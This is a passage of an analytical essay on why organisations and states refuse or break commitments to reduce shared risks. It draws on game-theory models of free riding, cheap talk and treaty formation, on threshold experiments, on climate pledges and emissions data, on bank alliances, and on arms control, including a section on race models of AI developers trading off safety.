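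| Explanation | Later start | Precise wording | Control of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construal level | More people agree | Practical burdens come to mind sooner, so fewer agree | No effect |
| Present bias | More people agree, but they balk when the cost arrives | No effect | Helps only if they lock the money away in advance |
| Vague agreement | The dispute comes later | Fewer sign, but those who do agree on what they owe | No effect |
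| Decoupling | No effect | Little effect unless outsiders check | Little effect while appearances still bring the rewards |
| Position-taking | Voting for it is easier if costs fall after an election | Voters see the costs, so fewer legislators vote for it | Little effect, since legislators already have it |
| Divided organisation | No effect | No effect | Fewer promises, more of them kept |

The experiments support the first column best, at least for measures that impose a personal burden. They show only that delaying a measure can win agreement to it. If the present-bias account is right, the same people will balk when the burden arrives unless something holds them to their earlier choice. The savings plan Save More Tomorrow, for example, signs employees up in advance to save part of their future pay rises.

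The evidence on wording is less direct. Support usually falls when a survey moves from a goal to a particular measure. This would be expected if vague wording made the goal easier to agree to, but a specific measure also shows people what they would have to give up, and the surveys can't separate the two effects. Records of kept promises are hard to interpret for a different reason. Parties that sign a precise promise may have intended to act anyway, so they would have a better record even if the wording had no effect.

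The same problem affects budgets. An organisation tends to give money to the departments whose work it already values, so departments with their own funds would keep more promises even if controlling the money made no difference. A fairer test would follow one department before and after it gained control of its budget, while its promises and leaders stayed much the same.

### From individuals to companies and states

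Participants in these experiments were spending their own money, and sometimes only imaginary money. Those in CLIMR were 21.6 years old on average. A company or ministry has accountants, lawyers and multi-year plans that can correct an individual's impatience, so we can't assume that a government discounts the future by half because students choosing films do something similar.

An organisation can behave as if it had present bias even when none of its members do. Suppose a coin toss each year decides which of two parties governs, and each party counts only the years when it is in office. The governing party has an even chance of being in office in any later year, so it gives later years half weight. It will agree to a measure that costs 10 next year and brings 16 the year after, because 0.5 × (16 − 10) = 3. Next year, the governing party will count the full cost and half the benefit, get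 0.5 × 16 − 10 = −2, and drop the measure.

The effect is probably weaker than this in practice, because real governments last longer than a year and most politicians care about something beyond their time in office. But a manager who expects to change jobs before a project delivers its benefits faces much the same calculation. Trying to make such a government or company more patient would address the wrong problem, since the people who balk may not be the people who agreed.

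Companies and states, unlike a person deciding whether to go to the gym, also have rivals. A company that keeps a costly promise may lose customers to a free rider, so it would have reason to refuse even with perfect self-control.

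## When is it rational for someone who takes a risk seriously to refuse?

Refusing a measure can be rational when the refuser would pay its full cost, others would get most of the benefit, and refusing would not lead anyone else to drop out. The ten towns around the polluted lake were in that position.

Suppose ten companies could each adopt a safety measure. Adopting it costs a company 10 and brings all ten companies a benefit of 3 each, because an accident at any of them would damage the whole industry. A company that adopts alone gets 3 − 10 = −7. If all ten adopt, each gets 30 − 10 = 20, but a company that stays out while the other nine adopt gets 27. Each company does better by 7 if it stays out, however many others adopt.

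Competition for customers makes this worse. Suppose the measure delays products, so that each adopter also loses sales worth 1 to every company that hasn't adopted. The first company to adopt now gets −7 − 9 = −16. If the other nine adopt, the tenth gets 27 + 9 = 36 by staying out and 20 by joining. The advantage of staying out has risen from 7 to 16, but if all ten adopt, each still gets 20, because no company then loses sales to another.

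Like the towns, the companies can sincerely want a safer industry, refuse to go first and still support a rule that binds all ten.

### Racing to be first

In a race to build a powerful technology, a team that is cautious gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

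A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*, so it costs ε/*n*. The two balance when

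*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows what the model implies for the chance of disaster when μ = 1, both in this case and when every team knows every capability.

| Teams | Losing to a rival, compared with a disaster | Chance of disaster if nobody knows capabilities | Chance of disaster if everybody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Just as bad | 50% | 67% |
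| 10 | Just as bad | 90% | 91% |
| 2 | A tenth as bad | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | A tenth as bad | 0% | 38% |

Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, and many still cut safety. How much they cut depends heavily on how much they fear losing. A team that expects a disaster to kill everyone, and still takes the risks in the top two rows, must believe that a rival's success would be about equally bad. Someone might believe that about a hostile government, but it is a much stronger claim than "we are in a race", and critics can fairly ask for a defence.

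The model covers a single race in which developers choose their level of safety once and make no agreements. *To regulate or not*, a 2019 model of a similar race, makes safe developers both pay a cost and move more slowly, but only the careless developer suffers any setback. A company has more reason to be careful when it would bear the damage itself than when most of it would fall on others.

The models also have different implications for secrecy. In the table, knowing everyone's capabilities makes disaster more likely, mainly because a leader who can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models two firms advancing under a shared risk of disaster and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep a slower pace. The difference probably arises because these firms can respond to each other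 over time, while the teams in the older model choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a company may be willing to slow down only while it is ahead.

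### Why saying so may not help

Even if all ten companies want the same outcome, they learn nothing from one another's promises to adopt the measure. Each company gains 3 for every other company it persuades to adopt it, so it has reason to make the promise whatever it plans to do itself.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how informative cheap talk can be when the speaker and the listener want similar things. Suppose only a company knows how dangerous its product is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants its rule to be exactly as strict as the danger requires, and the company wants the rule to be 0.1 laxer. If each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual rule and the one it wants, the regulator can't trust an exact figure, because the company would understate the danger. The most the company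 can credibly report is whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it wants a rule that is laxer by 0.25 or more, nothing it says is informative.

The alternative is a costly signal. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs, which a government pays regardless of what happens next, and tying hands, which costs the government something only if it breaks its word. Suppose one of the ten companies ties its hands by depositing 8, which it forfeits unless it adopts. Staying out while the others adopt would now bring 27 − 8 = 19, less than the 20 from joining, so the others can believe its promise. But the company would then also adopt if nobody else did, and lose 7, so it has good reason to hesitate before making the deposit.

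In this case, spending 8 on something irrecoverable, such as an advertising campaign about safety, would not show that a company is sincere. If the campaign persuaded the other nine to adopt, a sincere company would end up with 12 and a bluffer with 19, so the bluffer has more reason to pay for it.

### How many will sign a treaty that nobody can enforce?

No higher authority can make states keep their promises, so the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he concluded from two models that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would do without one.

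If we ignore the lost sales, a simpler model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) fits the ten companies. The companies that sign a pact decide together whether to adopt, and those outside it decide for themselves. Three signatories would each get 9 − 10 = −1 by adopting, so they wouldn't adopt. Four would each get 12 − 10 = 2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop adopting and the leaver's gain would fall from 2 to 0, so it stays. A fifth company would get 5 by joining but gets 12 by staying out, so the pact stops at four.

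The next table repeats the calculation for other benefits, with the cost still at 10.

| Benefit per adopter | Companies that sign | Total gain from the pact | Total gain if all ten adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

Participation falls from all ten companies when cooperation is barely worthwhile to almost none when it would be most valuable. With a benefit of 6, two companies gain by adopting even if the other eight do nothing. If a third joined, those two would keep adopting even after it left, so they couldn't keep it in by threatening to stop.

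In this version, Barrett assumed that signatories always keep their word. The failure comes entirely from companies that decline to sign, as they are free to do, so a stronger norm of keeping promises would not enlarge the pact.

Meeting year after year doesn't solve the problem either. The ten companies could agree to punish any cheat by abandoning the measure until the cheat had made amends by adopting it alone for a year. But the other nine would get only 3 each during that year, compared with 20 each if they forgave the cheat at once. They would therefore forgive it, and every company knows this in advance. With only four companies, the other three would get 3 each by punishing and 2 each by forgiving, so the threat is credible and the limit is again four.

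The result also holds when countries choose how much pollution to cut, rather than only whether to cut it. In a version of Barrett's model published by the FAO, the UN food agency, only three of ten identical countries sign a treaty, and it achieves about 12 per cent of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

In these models, all actors are identical, unlike real countries and companies. Barrett also warns against applying the theory to companies without care, because where the law lets firms cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court can enforce. The models also don't imply that large treaties always fail. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. Barrett adds that industrial countries would have wanted to ban the chemicals anyway, because the benefit to each was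 so much larger than the cost.

### What does a good record of compliance show?

Governments mostly keep the treaties they sign, although few treaties include penalties. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that breaches usually come from unclear wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that consultation is a better response than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that governments may comply because they choose easy treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less without making more mistakes because it has switched to simpler pieces. Judging a treaty requires knowing its depth, which they define as how far governments depart from what they would have done without it.

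In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no agreement. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's value. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

The history of trade fits this argument. As trade agreements became more demanding, governments made them easier to enforce. Under the old system, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. After the World Trade Organization replaced it, rulings took effect unless every member voted to reject them. Downs and colleagues also note that most cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Their evidence on depth is rougher than their argument, though, because nobody can observe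 what governments would have done without a treaty, and they admit their measure is crude.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied the problem statistically. A treaty screens if it attracts governments that would have complied anyway, and constrains if it changes what governments do. She examined Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports, using data on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for non-signatories.

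Much of the change came before governments signed, so that comparison is weaker evidence that the treaty works than it first appears. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF also encouraged governments to remove restrictions before they signed. After adjusting for unmeasured differences between countries that signed and those that didn't, von Stein concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

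In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply to von Stein's re-examination of Simmons's earlier study. They argue that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that expects to damage its reputation by breaking its word will sign only if it thinks it can comply, and will then try harder than others to comply when circumstances become difficult. Governments may also have removed restrictions early because they were preparing to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused that change.

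Simmons and Hopkins also dispute von Stein's figures. Simmons had estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, while von Stein's estimate was 13. When Simmons and Hopkins ran von Stein's model without the adjustment for unmeasured differences, the estimated effect rose only from 13 to 16 points, so most of the disagreement came from other modelling choices, especially how each study handled time. They also matched signatories with similar non-signatories and found effects close to Simmons's original estimate. However, matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured, so it can't rule out von Stein's explanation.

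Both sides accept that governments that sign differ from those that don't, so refusal may be a sign of honesty. The IMF advises countries to accept Article VIII only once they are satisfied they are unlikely to need restrictions. A government that supports open payments but expects a crisis therefore follows that advice by declining to sign.

### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can avoid the screening problem by assigning people to groups at random and setting the payoffs themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, every member lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Before contributing, the students proposed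 a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change.

Some groups knew that the threshold was 150, while others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. The size of the loss was also fixed for some groups and uncertain for others.

| | Known threshold, known loss | Known threshold, uncertain loss | Uncertain threshold, known loss | Uncertain threshold, uncertain loss |
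|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pledge per person | 14.7 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Average group contribution | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Groups that avoided the loss | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Students who faced an uncertain threshold pledged more than those who knew it but gave about half as much. The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips, a student who withholds five €1 chips saves €5 but loses €15.25. Nobody gains by refusing alone, so pledges help people coordinate, and 98 per cent of students who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. Two groups failed, each because one student gave far less than promised.

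If the threshold is uncertain, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. With a loss of €15, that chip is worth €0.20 to the student who gives it and €2 to the whole group, but an expensive one costs €1. The students face the same problem as the ten companies, and in this case most gave less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, so people can agree that a danger is grave and still refuse to act because nobody can tell them where it begins.

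In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was and found that behaviour changed sharply around the point where theory predicted cooperation would break down. So only a large enough reduction in uncertainty helps. Even an uncertain threshold leads people to cooperate more than no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

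Negotiators might still hope that public criticism would make people keep their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested this with 195 students in groups of five, giving each student five cheap chips and fifteen expensive ones. Every member would lose €20 if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Above 50, the chance of losing the money fell steadily, reaching zero at 100 chips. In three of the four versions, the students graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, halfway through the contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect payments.

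In all four versions, average pledges fell short of the group's target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Reviews raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. Grading at the end did best, with contributions 19 per cent higher than without grades and an average probability of loss of 62 per cent instead of 84. With only about ten groups in each version, though, the difference in contributions could easily be due to chance.

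Students' expectations of others mattered more. They gave about 0.77 more chips for each extra chip they expected the others to give on average. The 11 of 39 groups that gave at least 75 chips had almost no members who held back in the first round of contributions, while the six that gave 50 or fewer averaged more than one and a half such members. Seeing others hold back led conditional cooperators to give less in the second round. This experiment is better evidence for conditional cooperation than the climate survey's link between guesses and willingness to pay, because real money was at stake and students earned €1 for an accurate guess. But students who planned to give may still have expected others to give because they assumed others were like them.

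The students played for a few euros and represented only themselves, so the experiments are better evidence about which conditions make refusal more likely than about how often real organisations will refuse.

### Is the stated condition the real one?

Suppose one of the ten companies says that it would adopt the measure if the other nine did. It may be telling the truth. It may also be a free rider that would stay out and collect 27, or adoption may cost it 40 instead of 10, in which case even universal adoption would leave it 10 worse off. Barrett and Dannenberg could work out which choices were in a player's interest because they had set the payoffs. Outside the laboratory, only the company knows its costs, and it can misstate them without penalty.

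The other nine could offer a binding contract that takes effect only if all ten sign and lets each company check the rest. If the costs are as the company describes them, even a selfish company should sign, because 20 is better than nothing. One that refuses must have another reason, such as higher costs than it described, doubts about the measure or the checks, or a hope that the others will go ahead without it. We can't tell which from the theory. If the company signs, we learn that the deal is worthwhile for it, but not how much it cares about the risk.

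## Have climate pledges led to emissions cuts?

Climate pledges have probably led to some emissions cuts, but cheaper clean technology and national policies seem to explain more of the progress. Barrett's models imply that a treaty without an enforcer will either attract few members or require little of them. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, so it is a good test of what a treaty can achieve when it requires little.

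### How the Paris Agreement works

The Paris Agreement's goal is to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. It doesn't divide the necessary cuts among countries. Each government writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years, which should be stronger than the last. Some pledges are partly conditional, usually on money from richer countries.

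Governments must also report on their progress every two years and assess their collective progress every five. These requirements are legally binding, but governments have no legal duty to meet their targets. The agreement's compliance committee cannot impose penalties.

The design relies on publicity, as did the grades in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, which raised pledges more reliably than contributions. The latest national pledges were themselves weak. More than 137 countries submitted them, but together they would close less than 6 per cent of the gap to 1.5°C, according to *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott, 2026).

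### Two shortfalls

Countries can fall short of climate goals by pledging too little or by adopting policies too weak to meet their pledges. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates both shortfalls every year in its Emissions Gap Report.

Current pledges fall far short of the goal. UNEP concluded in October 2026 that warming will pass 1.5°C, and it now measures pledges against a path on which temperatures peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains that this path requires emissions in 2035 to be 45 per cent below their 2025 level, but current pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent even if every country met them. The difference is 16 billion tonnes a year, according to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The pledges are also 6 billion tonnes short of a path that keeps warming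 below 2°C. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

The gap between policies and pledges is smaller. The table compares UNEP's projections with those in Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment of government action.

| What governments do | Warming by 2100, UNEP | Warming by 2100, Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
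| Meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet all their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

UNEP estimates that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming in 2100, 1.3°C above the 1.5°C goal. Meeting current pledges would close only 0.2°C of that gap, because the pledges themselves are too weak. If governments also met their net-zero targets, the remaining gap would shrink from 1.1°C to 0.6°C. A net-zero target is a promise to cut emissions, usually by 2050 or later, until they are no larger than the amount removed from the atmosphere. Present bias and changes of government threaten these distant promises most.

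Warming could exceed these projections. *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (Jendrischik, 2026) gives a 66 per cent chance that warming will stay below UNEP's figure of 2.8°C and a 10 per cent chance that it will exceed 3.4°C.

The 2025 edition's findings, given in tonnes, are similar. The Mail & Guardian reported that the G20, a group of large economies that produces about three-quarters of the world's emissions, was on course to emit 2 to 4 billion tonnes more in 2030 than its members had pledged. Even if all countries kept their pledges, emissions would be 12 billion tonnes above a path that limits warming to 2°C.

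Meeting a climate pledge doesn't show that a government is good at keeping promises, because the pledge may require no cuts. A country whose emissions are already heading for 90 can pledge to keep them below 95 and then do nothing. Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"* notes that existing policies were likely to bring seven G20 members to their 2030 targets, while nine were off track or uncertain. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj, who contributed to the 2026 edition, wrote in a public thread on the findings that countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would achieve (Rogelj 2026).

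Rogelj also warned against reading the latest figure as good news. The 2035 gap is 16 billion tonnes, but it would have been 25 billion measured against the old 1.5°C path. The gap shrank because that path is no longer achievable and was replaced by one that allows higher emissions in 2035 and a higher peak temperature.

### Progress since 2015

The outlook has nevertheless improved since governments adopted the Paris Agreement. In 2015 Climate Action Tracker estimated that the policies then in place would lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.7°C now. UNEP reported in 2023 that emissions had been projected to rise by 16 per cent between 2015 and 2030 under the policies in place when the agreement was adopted, but by 3 per cent under 2023 policies.

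Actual emissions also grew more slowly, by 0.8 per cent a year after 2015 compared with 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, Carbon Brief reports. If the earlier rate had continued, the world would have emitted about 64 billion tonnes in 2025, over 5 billion more than it did. But emissions still rose over the past decade, as 63 countries cut theirs by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes and 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

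Most of the improvement in projected warming came early. Climate Action Tracker put warming under current policies at 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and has since raised it slightly to 2.7°C, mainly because of better data. It says overall climate action has stalled for five years. UNEP's projection fell from 3.1°C in its 2024 edition to 2.8°C in its 2025 edition, partly because its method changed. Small year-to-year changes in these projections are therefore weak evidence of what governments have done.

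### Which pledges do experts believe?

The bottom row of the table depends most on net-zero targets, so their credibility matters. In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), Rogelj and colleagues rated 35 targets on whether they were legally binding, whether the government had a credible plan for reaching them, and whether existing policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade. They had "lower" or "much lower" confidence in about 90 per cent of the targets, including those of China and the United States. The European Union, Britain and New Zealand scored well. The median estimate of warming was 2.6°C if governments only continued their existing policies and 1.7°C if they met every target, so most of that improvement depended on targets in which the researchers had little confidence.

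In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022), Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg surveyed 829 experts in climate policy and diplomacy. The experts considered bolder pledges more credible. They rated Europe's pledges among the most ambitious and the most credible, and had much less confidence in the United States. Differences in credibility followed the stability and quality of a country's political institutions more closely than its economic costs and benefits from cutting emissions.

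That result fits the earlier example of two parties that alternate in office. A climate pledge lasts longer than most governments, so the experts had to judge whether a future government would keep a promise it had not made. Their answers are opinions, and they may have trusted Europe's pledges partly because of its reputation. But the United States has since left the Paris Agreement, as the sceptics would have expected.

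The ratings by Rogelj and colleagues have a more mixed record so far. Climate Action Tracker now lists New Zealand, one of their three high scorers, among the countries rolling back climate action "at a staggering level". Even when a target is set in law, a later parliament can weaken the policies meant to achieve it.

### What does it cost to leave?

If breaking a climate promise were expensive, governments would hesitate to withdraw from it. Two withdrawals give some idea of the price.

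Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, the predecessor of the Paris Agreement. Kyoto gave rich countries binding targets for 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, and lost the right to sell emissions permits. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced Canada would withdraw, saying compliance would mean sending 14 billion Canadian dollars abroad to buy permits. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended.

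Kyoto's penalty applied only to members, and any member could leave with a year's notice, so it could deter a breach only if the consequences of leaving were at least as serious. When Canada left, other governments criticised it but did not impose sanctions. Reputation may have mattered to the Canadian government, since it waited to leave until the bill was nearly due, but it valued its reputation less than what it saved by leaving.

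The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it until November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

Leaving Paris is harder to explain than leaving Kyoto, because Paris doesn't penalize members that miss their targets. Trump may have benefited at home by showing his voters that he rejected the whole project. Or governments may find pledging and reporting somewhat unwelcome even without penalties. The US government asked UNEP to remove American data from the 2025 report, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, a reposted news article. It would have had little reason to ask if it didn't mind having its data compared.

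The withdrawal raised UNEP's projection of warming if all countries keep their pledges by about 0.1°C. Climate Action Tracker estimates the increase at 0.06 to 0.07°C. These figures mostly reflect the loss of a pledge. UNEP's projection for current policies was 2.8°C in both 2025 and 2026, because the policies in place had never been enough to keep that pledge.

If governments were cutting emissions only because others were, the departure of the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, from the Paris Agreement should have led them to do less. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than those of any other country, but every other major economy in the top 20 either cut its emissions or slowed their growth, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). One year is a short test, and the departure became official only in 2026, but this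 supports Aklin and Mildenberger's view that domestic politics drives climate policy more than the fear that other countries will free ride. It also means that leaving had few consequences for the United States, since no country retaliated by polluting more.

### What became of companies' targets?

Many companies set emissions targets for 2020, so the results can be checked. Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 of these companies in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025).

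| Outcome by 2020 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on the target | 320 | 31% |

Among companies whose results are known, 88 per cent met their 2020 emissions targets, so it would be unfair to call the targets empty. But the companies that stopped reporting probably did less well. Some companies may also have met their targets by accident, because the pandemic closed many factories and offices that year. We also don't know how many targets only described cuts that companies already expected to make.

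News media covered only three of the 88 failures. Companies that failed saw no significant change in their share price, the tone of their press coverage, their environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet their press coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets. A company that never intended to cut emissions would therefore have gained by announcing a target and lost nothing by missing it. This made the announcements cheap talk, and it is close to the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

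### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks tried to make their climate pledges firmer by making them jointly. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which UNEP's finance arm convened in April 2021, required members to bring the emissions of the companies they financed to net zero by 2050, set interim targets for 2030 and report each year. It grew to more than 140 banks with about two-fifths of the world's banking assets. In principle, this should have suited banks that were willing to act if others did, because a bank that turned away an oil company would worry less about losing the business to a rival that had made the same pledge.

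US Republican politicians attacked the alliance and similar groups, arguing that competitors who agree to limit lending may be breaking antitrust law. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Trump's election, and the other five largest US banks followed by early January. Canada's largest banks left soon afterwards. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to relax the requirement to align with 1.5°C, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. In October the members voted to close the alliance.

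The order of events fits two explanations. Conditional cooperators would leave once enough of their rivals had gone, while banks that had joined for their reputation would leave once membership began to harm it or attract lawsuits. The American banks left first and together, just as political pressure to leave grew, which suggests that politics started the withdrawals. The later European departures look more like a response to the earlier ones.

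Several of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets. Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 target about ten weeks after leaving the alliance.

The closure may not have changed lending much. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez studied loans in 19 European countries in *Business as Usual* (2024). Banks with climate commitments lent less to the sectors they had targeted for cuts, but so did banks without commitments. The committed banks' borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets. Either the commitments had no effect or whatever led the committed banks to lend less to these sectors affected the other banks too.

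### Are the pledges empty?

The Kyoto Protocol allows a test of whether countries that made climate pledges emitted less than they would have otherwise, because some countries took on targets and others did not. All 36 countries that stayed in the protocol for the whole first period complied, according to a 2016 study by Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, though nine of them had to buy permits. Much of this was easy because the economies of the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990, the baseline year for the cuts, so those countries met their targets without trying.

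Governments already planning to cut emissions were more likely to accept Kyoto targets, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the targets themselves. To address this, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) uses membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on a target, since joining the court suggests a general liking for treaties but shouldn't affect emissions directly. The paper estimates that Kyoto targets cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. But the carbon footprint of its residents' consumption did not change, because the country imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere. Kyoto's targets were also binding on paper, so voluntary Paris pledges could well do less.

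A more hopeful account is that pledges coordinate expectations. A company deciding whether to build a solar factory needs to know whether anyone will buy the panels in ten years. If 190 governments announce that they plan to move to clean energy, the factory looks like a safer investment. Once many companies have built factories, panels become cheap enough that the governments' plans look sensible. This can work even if none of the pledges is enforceable. UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with lowering temperature projections and encouraging renewable energy, policies and targets, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

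The mechanism is plausible, but its timing fits the evidence poorly. China, the United States, India and many others announced net-zero targets in 2020 and 2021, and the outlook under current policies has barely changed since. *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) notes that the past year's new pledges made a negligible difference to UNEP's projections. Some of the effect may still come, because factories and power stations take years to build.

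Cheaper technology is a rival explanation for the progress made so far. Electricity from large solar plants became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, and its price had already fallen by more than half by 2015. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) reports that since the Paris Agreement, renewable capacity has grown three times faster than expected and solar power seven times faster. Forecasters in 2015 knew what governments had pledged, so something other than the pledges probably caused most of the unexpected growth.

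Government policies helped make low-carbon technology cheap. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) attributed about 60 per cent of the fall in solar panel prices between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market, such as Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity. Most of these policies predate the Paris Agreement, and they were expensive when they began. The few governments that paid for them early helped lower the price for everyone else.

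Cheap technology is not enough to cut emissions either. American emissions rose in 2025 because electricity demand grew and coal power rebounded, although solar panels were cheaper than ever. Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and found only 63 cases in which emissions fell sharply. Most involved several policies, often including a carbon price, the kind of measure voters in rich countries like least.

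The evidence suggests that technology and national policy were the main causes of the progress since 2015, and that the pledges themselves made a smaller, uncertain contribution. Many governments did more than they would have accepted a decade earlier, and the simplest explanation is that doing so became cheaper. In Kaiser and Wilson's terms, acting became less difficult while governments' attitudes stayed much the same.

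## Why have arms control declarations gone further than arms control?

Governments can sign a declaration and keep all their weapons, but an arms control treaty makes them give something up. It also usually lets a rival check that they have, which can be harder to accept than the limit itself. Cheaper solar panels have made it easier for countries to cut emissions whatever others do, but a country gains more from hiding a missile when its rival has none.

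### Promises that required little

In August 1928 fifteen countries, including the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact and renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Most other states later joined. The pact set no limits on armies or warships, had no means of enforcement, and left its members free to defend themselves. The US Senate approved it in January 1929 by 85 votes to 1, and within weeks voted to build fifteen new cruisers. The two votes could be consistent, since a senator who doubted that the pact would restrain anyone had good reason to want cruisers. When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it claimed to be acting in self-defence.

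The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 combines a precise obligation with a vague one. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article VI commits every member to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical target and provides for no inspections. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but Article VI probably contributed little to the decline. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) credits binding, verified agreements between Washington and Moscow with helping to contain the arms race. The end of the Cold War also made large arsenals less useful to both.

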